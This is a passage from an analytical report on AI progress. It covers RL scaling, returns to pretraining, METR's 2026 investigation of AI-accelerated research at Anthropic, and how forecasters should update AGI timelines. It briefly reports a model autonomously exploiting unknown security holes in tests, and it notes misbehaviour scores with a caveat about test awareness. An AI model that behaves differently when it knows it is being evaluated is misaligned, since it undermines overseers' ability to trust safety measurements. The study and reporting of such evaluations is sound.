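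A straight stretch of the curve doesn't show how far away the ceiling is, because the middle of an S-curve looks almost straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line and an S-curve to each of two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then extended the runs to almost twice the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other, trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems, began to level off, a difference they could not have predicted from the early data.

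Forecasts were also less reliable outside mathematics, especially for coding and planning. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to the Qwen model and to one of Google's Gemma models, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon require RL on checkable tasks to improve performance on other kinds of work, and in this study, whether it did depended on the base model, the training data and the test.

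Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their RL-trained versions when both get enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues often saw the same pattern in mathematics, but not on a planning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved. On that task, RL raised the success rate with one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. RL can therefore extend what a model achieves within a realistic number of tries. The analysis by Cheng and colleagues suggests that RL could do this by making rare but valid strategies more common, without creating new ones.

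In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the results of RL depend on pretraining. They trained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, a model's pretraining loss predicted its score after RL very well, and the predictions improved as RL compute grew. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A test with a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics showed the same pattern.

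This is better evidence that pretraining and RL reinforce each other than the comparisons between commercial models are. It also means that companies can't count on RL to make up for weaker pretraining. If a company can no longer lower its pretraining loss, RL starts from a weaker model than it otherwise would and gains less from each further increase in compute.

Shen and colleagues used their fitted law to estimate how a developer should divide compute between pretraining and RL. As the total budget grew, the best share for RL rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter one, so pretraining still took most of the compute at every size. Their budgets reached at most 1e21 FLOP, and the percentages may not apply to frontier models, which use tens of thousands of times as much. Most useful work also lacks the kind of checking program that chess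 has, which is never wrong.

### The end of cheap growth

RL improved models so quickly in 2024 and 2025 partly because the compute used for it started from almost nothing. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1. The table shows how total compute changes as RL grows and pretraining stays the same.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the previous row |
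|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds little to the total training bill, and a hundredfold increase only doubles it. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5 and each one after that by nearly ten, so a company can make the cheap increases only once.

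Growth in RL compute would also slow sharply. According to an estimate in Epoch's account of GPT-5, developers were increasing RL compute tenfold every four months in 2025. Amodei says compute has been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, the 5.5-fold increase in a company's total compute would take about 19 months, and the 9.2-fold increase would take two years. If better methods also made RL four times as efficient each year, a tenfold increase in effective RL compute would take about 11 months, still almost three times as long as in 2025.

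*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026 by an outside observer, applies this reasoning to METR's measurements. Time horizons had been doubling about every three and a half months, compared with seven months before 2024. The post attributes much of the speedup to the growth of RL and expects the slower rate to return in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute. On that view, two years at the faster rate would have put models two years ahead of the old trend, and they would keep that lead.

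There is little public evidence of how close companies are to this point. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model. This took about 100,000 chip-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of pretraining compute. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that it had already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close. This evidence is a year or more old, and RL was growing so fast in 2025 that it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

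RL's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours or FLOP. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of every 80 chips to generate attempts and the other 16 to update the model. Generating text usually leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle than pretraining does, so RL can take up half of a developer's chip-hours well before it accounts for half of the FLOP.

RL may still have room to grow even when it uses as much compute as pretraining. Ord's argument is strongest if pretraining already uses about as much compute as a company can afford. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP, including post-training. If such a model used 5e25 FLOP each for pretraining and RL, ten times the RL would bring the total to 5.5e26. The cluster planned for Abilene could do that much arithmetic in a few weeks, although an RL run would take longer because it uses the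 chips less fully. A company in that position could still afford one tenfold increase, and perhaps a second. Ord used a different method to reach a similar estimate, allowing for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL before cheap growth ends.

### Postponing a slowdown or replacing pretraining

RL only postpones a slowdown if its ceiling depends mainly on the base model. Developers would use up the cheap increases, approach the ceiling and then need a better base model to improve further. The chess results and the larger model's higher ceiling in Khatri's experiments suggest this. The slowdown would come sooner if gains on checkable tasks didn't carry over to other work, or if the cost of the tokens models needed kept rising relative to what a person would charge. Mathematics and programming scores could keep rising after progress elsewhere had slowed, so a forecaster who looked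 only at those benchmarks would notice the slowdown late.

For RL to replace pretraining as the main source of progress, developers would have to keep raising the best performance RL can reach from the same base model, by finding new tasks, better checking programs and better methods. RL would also have to solve problems that the base model can't solve in any practical number of attempts, and improve work unlike its training tasks. The finished model would have to remain much cheaper than the people whose work it does. Each of these has happened in some experiment or product, but nobody has shown all of them together in a frontier model with an unchanged base.

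Even then, RL would probably not sustain the recent pace by itself. If compute grows threefold a year and methods improve fourfold, effective RL compute would grow about twelvefold a year. If each tenfold increase still adds the 6.5 AECI points that separated o3 from o1, RL would add about 7 points a year. Anthropic's models gained about 23 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Better methods could increase RL's contribution, and longer reasoning would add something, but RL would have to become about three times as productive to match that pace. A forecast of early AGI that assumes no further gains from pretraining therefore depends on either a large improvement in RL methods or a source of progress that neither pretraining nor RL now provides.

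## What the larger models of 2026 show

If reinforcement learning can't account for the recent pace of Claude's progress by itself, most of that progress had another source. It could be larger base models, better algorithms, or the growing use of AI in AI research. A forecaster needs to tell these apart, because only a gain from size directly supports the assumption that a training run a hundred times as large as GPT-4's will pay off.

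### Capability scores in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once its models' losses fell below 0.8, compared with 0.876 for GPT-4.5. Supporters of scaling expected new abilities of this sort but had not named these in advance, so index scores are a fairer test.

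The best public models kept improving at roughly the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, which is 14 or 15 points a year on its index, the ECI. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. On the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of improvement moved in opposite directions. Each yearly figure below is the average rate of change between the two models in that row.

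| AECI series | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024: 127 | o3, April 2025: 149 | 24 |
| OpenAI | o3, April 2025: 149 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: 176.4 | 17 |
| Claude, released models | 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024: 130 | 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 140.5 | 16 |
| Claude, released models | 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 140.5 | Opus 5.5, September 2026: 177.4 | 23 |
| Claude, internal models | August 2026: 175.8 | November 2026: 186.3 | 42 |

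OpenAI's scores rose more slowly after o3 than before it, even though its pretraining loss fell much faster. One explanation is that the easy gains from RL were running out just as stronger base models arrived, so pretraining maintained OpenAI's pace without increasing it. Anthropic's pace did increase, but the figure of 42 points a year covers only three models over three months, so the next model could easily change it.

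Anthropic's scores also depend on when the company calculated them. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) takes its figures from the appendix to METR's November report, which puts Mythos 5.1 at 172.5, Opus 5.5 at 174.5 and an unreleased model called Model 4 at 178.6. Kaplan's December figures put Opus 5.5 at 177.4, so Anthropic seems to have rescaled the index in between. Comparing METR's score for Opus 5.5 with Kaplan's for the November model therefore gives 11.8 points of progress instead of 8.9. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* mentions an earlier problem with the scale, which Anthropic reportedly anchored to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

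### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations.

| Evidence | Larger runs | Better algorithms | AI-assisted research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models from the same months | Stay on the old trend | Improve faster too | Improve faster too |
| Progress after the first large model | Returns to the old rate, unless runs keep growing faster | Depends on the next discovery | Keeps speeding up as the assistants improve |
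| Loss reached with a given amount of compute | Unchanged | Falls | Falls faster and faster |
| Start of the speedup | With the first large run | At any time | After the assistants become useful |

Anthropic may also have been catching up. In April 2025, o3 was 8.5 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the AECI, while in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 was 3 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* attributes much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record to closing that gap. A company that is behind can copy known ideas, so it can improve faster than the leader for a while. This would explain why Anthropic sped up while the ECI frontier did not, but not the gains Anthropic made after it took the lead.

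### The case for size

Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviewed the evidence soon after Mythos Preview appeared. On Anthropic's index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. It also cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to him that it was about five times as large. He considered four explanations: chance or catching up, an unusually large increase in training compute, a breakthrough in general agentic skills, and more productive researchers. He found the first two most plausible. An unusually large run would bring future gains forward, but Anthropic couldn't keep increasing compute at that rate.

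Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup depended heavily on one model, Mythos Preview. With a bend in the trend line at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the bend at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of more than four. Taken literally, the second estimate means that Anthropic made over eight months of progress at the earlier rate in two months, but there are so few data points after the bend that Mythos Preview largely determines the slope.

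Todd also suggested that if Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about 6 hours 80% of the time on METR's tests, that would confirm six months of progress in two months. Naam's chart of METR's results puts it at 4 hours. That is a large improvement on Opus 4.6, which managed about one hour, but less than Todd expected from the AECI. Horizons at a 50% success rate are less useful here. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the test.

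The best evidence that size explains Mythos Preview's higher score is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later. Opus 4.7 belonged to the smaller Opus line, and its score fell on the old trend. If research had sped up across the company, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. On the graph Anthropic published that April, Mythos Preview was at about 161, roughly 5 points above the old trend's 156. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points. The comparison between the two Claude models is loose because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute either one used, and Opus 4.7 may have trained on text written by Mythos Preview.

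Anthropic's graphs show a similar step when Mythos arrived, in both the amount of code its engineers merged and the success rate of their coding sessions. The step looks more like the arrival of a larger model than like AI speeding up its own development, which is how Anthropic presents it. That kind of feedback loop should produce a curve that steepens gradually. More code also doesn't make new data centres open sooner. Faster research can partly make up for that by reducing the compute needed, until the researchers run out of chips for experiments.

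Size explains the later models less well. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Compute may still have contributed to the progress Anthropic was already making, and Mythos Preview may have been a much larger run than its predecessors. But after a one-off jump in size, progress should have returned to its old rate. Instead, the AECI rose by 16.4 points from Fable 5 in June to the internal model of November, about two and a half times as fast as before. Unless Anthropic also trained the internal models with far more compute, something else was driving progress by then.

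Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's statement about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

### The case for better algorithms

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reached a lower pretraining loss than Mythos Preview had in April. It also scored 2.8 points higher on the AECI than Fable 5.1, which came out a month earlier. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is a further-trained Fable 5, which implies that the Fable models all have about the same number of parameters. If they do, a smaller model overtook a larger one within weeks. Anthropic could have done this by training the smaller model on much more text, but better methods are the likelier explanation, because the company says most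 of its 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP.

Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend but, after interviewing the people involved, attributed them to human research rather than AI-accelerated research. It withheld the details as too sensitive to publish. It held its conclusion about AI-driven research "with less confidence than for any prior model".

OpenAI's results are harder to interpret. According to thezvi, OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-4.5 on loss, which would be good evidence for better algorithms if it was trained with much less compute, but OpenAI hasn't said how much it used.

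Determining whether people or AI systems found the better algorithms requires information about how a company does its research, which losses and scores don't provide. METR went to Anthropic to collect that information.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, and data on compute, code and staff. They also interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR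 would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, it would be progressing 1.2 times as fast without AI assistance, so AI accounts for 40% of current progress. That share would be 18% if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, and 53% if it were three times as fast.

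The measured speedup depends on the newest models. The Opus 5.5 system card, about six weeks earlier, had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the Haiku 5.5 card later gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi notes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The evidence that the acceleration continued after Mythos therefore depends heavily on a few models that outsiders can't test. The statistical interval may also be too narrow. If METR chose October 2025 as the turning point after seeing the scores, the interval leaves out the uncertainty about that choice.

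METR lists other reasons for caution. The benchmarks contain tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress may have been slower on messier work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration would also look too large if Anthropic had understated its earlier progress. METR adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would have the same effect.

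The timing suggests that AI assistance was not the first cause. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Anthropic's later adoption of large-scale RL, which nostalgebraist proposed as the cause, would fit the early part. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

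Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking most of this. Sam McCandlish accepts that they make METR's work harder to verify, but says that revealing what drives the speedup would give other companies a road map for going faster. His full reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. METR accepts free access and computing credits from AI companies, but no payment. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating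 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so a wish to impress investors would have given it a motive to exaggerate instead.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Employees' estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's extra output doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

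Code output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated under several economic models that coding agents must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if AI systems write longer programs than people do. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

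Making researchers more productive speeds up progress less than proportionally, because they also need chips to test their ideas. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold increase in researchers' productivity would speed up progress about 1.2 times. Anthropic, whose staff had reported a fourfold gain, was more pessimistic in April and thought that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40-fold. The table extends both estimates by assuming that the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of researcher productivity, with an exponent of about 0.39 for Todd and 0.19 for Anthropic.

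| Researchers' productivity | Pace of progress, from Todd's estimate | Pace of progress, from Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Kwa's lower bound) | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times (staff reports for Mythos Preview) | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 times (staff reports in October) | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |

If AI raised the pace from 1.2 to 2 times the old rate, it multiplied the pace by 1.67. On Todd's estimate, researchers would have to be about four times as productive to achieve that. On Anthropic's estimate, they would have to be about 15 times as productive, which is more than even the staff claim. METR's conclusion is therefore plausible, but much of the evidence for it is not public. The published evidence supports the view that AI caused part of the acceleration better than it supports the specific figure of 80%.

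Large models could also have an indirect benefit by helping researchers find better algorithms. The gains would appear in later and possibly smaller models, so someone comparing run sizes with scores would credit the algorithms. Mythos Preview may have helped in this way, since Anthropic staff started using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare research teams that had the large model with similar teams that didn't.

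### Four models with the same post-training

The comparison called for in section 2, between larger and smaller base models with the same post-training, is only partly available. The closest example is Anthropic's batch of Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Comparing models within this batch avoids much of the problem of comparing models from different companies or years.

The top two differed by 2 AECI points and 0.006 in loss, which allows a rough estimate of how much pretraining contributed to progress over time. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.013 and the AECI rose by 9.5 points. If each 0.006 drop in loss corresponds to 2 points, as it did within the batch, the stronger base accounts for about 4.3 of those points, a little under half. Post-training and other changes account for the other 5.2. This estimate doesn't separate the effect of extra compute from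 that of better pretraining methods.

The estimate is fragile because it depends on a 2-point gap. If the true gap was 1 point, pretraining's share falls to under a quarter, and if it was 3 points, the share rises to about two thirds. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a higher score. An internal model from August had a loss of 0.238, compared with 0.243 for Opus 5.5, but scored 1.6 points lower, though it may have received less post-training.

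The batch's misbehaviour scores improved with each step up in size. IT之家 gives scores of 3.10 for Sonnet and 2.79 for Opus, which lie between those of Haiku and Fable. Subject to Kaplan's caveat about test awareness, this suggests that larger base models respond better to the same post-training in at least one respect, though it doesn't show that they gain more ability from it.

The batch can't show how much ten times the training compute improves a model, because Anthropic hasn't published the compute used for each one. The smaller models may also have learned from text that larger ones wrote, which would make size look less useful than it is. If Fable 5.2 does have the same base as Fable 5 with further training, it differs from Opus 5.5 in training history as well as size. The result is modest evidence that a stronger base still helps after extensive RL.

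### Slower gains in real research work

Naam mainly objects that benchmark gains overstate what the models can do in practice. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly figures on how often its models succeeded at researchers' actual tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person, and it updated them in November. Google published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon. Naam calculates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for impossible requests and faulty tools.

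In METR's sample, each additional 5 ECI points doubled the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time. Extending that relationship gives benchmark-based estimates of about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their real figures. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster. The remaining factor of three or four probably reflects unclear instructions, connections to other work and goals that change along the way.

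Naam also argues that the gap is growing. From June to October, the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicted. Sutskever's criticism would lead us to expect this kind of result, with scores rising faster than performance on work unlike the training tasks. But researchers choose which tasks to give a model, and if they gave better models harder or vaguer tasks of the same length, the success rate could stay flat while the models improved. OpenAI could test for this by giving old and new models the same set of real tasks. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

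These figures don't favour any of the three explanations for the AECI jump, since they don't compare models of different sizes or research with and without AI. They do show limits on how AI can assist research. A model that is reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes can't run a research project alone, but it can still save a researcher many hours if someone checks its work. Similarly, METR reports that Anthropic staff said AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant and that its fully autonomous contributions are still small.

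## How much a disappointing or impressive run should move an AGI date

If a forecaster decides that larger training runs improve models only half as much as expected, how far they should push back their AGI date depends on how much of the progress in their forecast came from larger runs. A forecaster who expects most progress to come from better algorithms can keep almost the same date even after a very poor result.

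### A formula for the date

A simple model measures the remaining distance to AGI in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute:

T = G / (r × c + a)

T is the number of years to the target, and G is the number of orders of magnitude still needed. Training compute grows by c orders of magnitude a year, and better algorithms and data add another a orders of magnitude a year. The return on compute, r, is 1 if a tenfold increase in compute helps as much as the forecaster assumed, and 0.5 if it helps half as much.

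Suppose the target is 6 orders away, compute grows fivefold a year (0.70 orders) and algorithms improve threefold a year (0.48 orders):

full return: 6 / (0.70 + 0.48) ≈ 5.1 years

half the return: 6 / (0.35 + 0.48) ≈ 7.3 years

Halving the return delays AGI by a little over two years. If extra compute brought no gains, the wait would be 12.6 years. An impressive run that raised r to 1.5 would make the wait 3.9 years. A run that performs as expected shouldn't move the date, because the formula already includes continued growth in compute and continued gains from it.

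These inputs are illustrative. Fivefold growth matches Epoch AI's estimate for the largest runs, but nobody knows how many orders of magnitude remain. A return of r = 0.5 is a realistic pessimistic case, because GPT-4.5's published loss fell by about as much as the scaling law predicts for three or four times GPT-4's compute. With a lower loss floor, r could be as low as 0.2, which gives almost 10 years. If a tokenizer change explains the shortfall, r could be close to 1.

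The split between compute and algorithms matters as much as r. In the example, compute supplies 59% of the yearly progress. If it supplied only a fifth of the same total, halving its return would delay AGI by about seven months. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP points towards a smaller share for compute. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish also expects progress may keep speeding up without much larger runs, as AI takes on more of the algorithms research.

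Estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms vary widely. A discussion of the forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* includes figures implying that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 16- to 26-fold a year. One participant found those figures reasonable for benchmark scores but thought they overstated algorithmic progress. The figures are also for catching up with existing abilities, which is easier than reaching new ones.

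### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies one rate of return to all training compute, although RL has its own rate. A forecaster can include RL in the algorithmic term, but some of RL's recent contribution came from cheap early growth that companies can't repeat.

AI-assisted research, to which METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speedup, could raise the algorithmic term every year. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speedup, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted. If AI doubled the algorithmic term in the example, the wait would be 3.6 years with the full return on compute and 4.6 years with half that return. The difference would actually be somewhat larger, because a disappointing run would also leave researchers with a weaker AI to help them.

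Compute growth may also slow. The post *METR Time Horizons* argues that continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also assumes slower growth in compute and staff further out. In the last row of the table, compute grows fivefold a year for four years and then 50% a year. A weak return delays AGI more in that case, because more of the remaining distance falls in the slow period.

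| Assumptions | Years with full return | Years with half the return | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 5.1 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Only 3 orders needed | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Compute grows threefold a year | 6.3 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| AI doubles the algorithmic term | 3.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Algorithms improve 16-fold a year | 3.2 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Compute growth slows after four years | 6.0 | 8.8 | 2.8 |

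### A weak result as evidence

A forecaster has to treat the result of a single run as evidence, because one run can't establish the return on compute. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the prior odds of early AGI by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if AGI is coming early divided by its probability if AGI is coming late.

The probabilities in this example are invented. A forecaster starts with even odds that AGI will arrive by 2032. Suppose larger pretraining runs are the only way to get there that soon. A weak result would then be surprising if AGI does arrive by 2032, so the forecaster gives it a 10% chance in that case and a 60% chance if AGI arrives later. Seeing a weak result changes the odds from 1:1 to 1:6, and the probability of AGI by 2032 falls from 50% to 14%.

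AGI might instead arrive early through RL and better algorithms. A weak pretraining result would then be as likely as it would be if AGI were to arrive late, at 60%. The table shows how the result's weight depends on how likely the forecaster thinks it is that early AGI would come by one of these other routes.

| Share of early-AGI cases that use another route | Chance of a weak result if AGI is early | Probability of early AGI after a weak result | After a strong result |
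|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 14% | 69% |
| 50% | 35% | 37% | 62% |
| 80% | 50% | 45% | 56% |
| 100% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

With a share of 80%, a weak result lowers the probability by only 5 points. The drop is also small for people who start further apart, with an insider moving from 80% to 77% and a generalist from 20% to 17%. If both believed that pretraining was the only route, the insider would fall to 40% and the generalist to 4%. If only the insider expects RL to work, the insider falls only to 77% while the generalist falls to 4%, so the same run leaves them further apart in relative terms.

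The evidence is weaker still if the run itself may have been flawed. Suppose any large run has a 30% chance of disappointing because of engineering mistakes, poor data or a misjudged size, whatever the true return. Then, even if pretraining is the only route, a weak result lowers the probability of early AGI only to 34%, instead of 14%.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to the full return and 30% to half, for an average wait of 5.7 years under the formula. A run then produces a result three times as likely under the half return as under the full one. The probability of the half return rises to 56%, and the average wait to 6.3 years. With these numbers, one fairly convincing disappointment makes the expected date about seven months later.

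### How forecasters have updated

*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* makes the most direct case for later dates. It argues that people who had expected AGI soon because of scaling laws should have moved their dates back a good deal after GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and mostly hadn't. It reasons that if good results moved a forecast one way, bad results should move it back by the same amount. Bayes' rule requires equal moves only when both results were equally likely beforehand. In the first row of the table, the forecaster gave a weak result a 35% chance, so it moves the probability by 36 points, while a strong result moves it by 19. People who were surest of success should therefore move even further than the post suggests, provided they had counted on pretraining alone.

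In a reply, Nesov objected that GPT-4.5 was too small a step. It had perhaps three times the compute of the newer models people were comparing it with. He expected systems by 2028 to 2030 to supply 120 to 250 times GPT-4.5's compute, and he thought people could learn little about an increase that large from a threefold one. He added that nobody had seen GPT-4.5 with reasoning. Another reader argued that pretraining only has to reach the level at which RL can turn a base model into an automated AI researcher. The author partly agreed but still favored a large change. In terms of the formula, that reader was saying that G is smaller than people think, which would also make a weak return matter less.

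Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, counted large runs as evidence. He had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than before, and several runs he considered much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps. He included GPT-5 among them, although its run was probably too small to test scale. In the version Redwood Research published, he estimated that in about four years models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, and that AI research might then start to speed up substantially.

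The speedup seems to have come sooner than forecast. *METR Time Horizons* had also predicted that research would go about twice as fast once models reached horizons of around six months, which it expected in early 2028. METR reported roughly that pace at Anthropic in October 2026, when no published measurement showed horizons close to six months. Both forecasts examined compute and RL closely but appear to have underestimated how early AI would become useful as a research assistant.

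The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its dates three times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier after adding two new ways of estimating how much progress remains.

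Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August 2026, thought an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of about 20, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. For that excess to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. This calculation doesn't include the return on a larger run. The group's other methods extrapolate revenue and METR's time horizons.

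The full model does include compute, assuming that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of ECI points and that software research adds more each year. The AI Futures Project set the model to match the current ECI score and growth rate, so a disappointing run would affect the forecast only after it slowed the index, revenue or uplift. The August update comes closest to discussing pretraining returns when Brendan Halstead mentions a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that might have produced above-trend progress in 2026.

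In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast for a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). At that point, a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. They attributed the change to METR's estimate, which implied an AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

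In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi (thezvi) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He questioned whether a few points on Anthropic's graph should move forecasts so much, since the companies had been reporting faster progress for months. His criticism also applies to GPT-4.5, because someone who moves their date by years after one model probably gave too little weight to earlier evidence.

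In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord predicted that progress would show "appreciable slowing in 2027+", citing RL's poor scaling and the earlier stall in the growth of pretraining compute. The stall concerns how much compute companies added, so it would lower c in the formula without changing r.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel in April and May 2026. The median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are forecasters with exceptional records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Together, the experts' figures suggest roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

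| Forecast | Date or direction | Does it cite returns from large runs? |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* | Later, no date given | Yes, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Reliable on month-long tasks in about 2029 | Yes, along with time horizons |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder around 2028 | Barely, through one remark about a rumour |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | The stated reason is METR's estimate |
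| Ord, 2026 | Slower progress from 2027 | Partly, but mainly RL and slower growth in compute |
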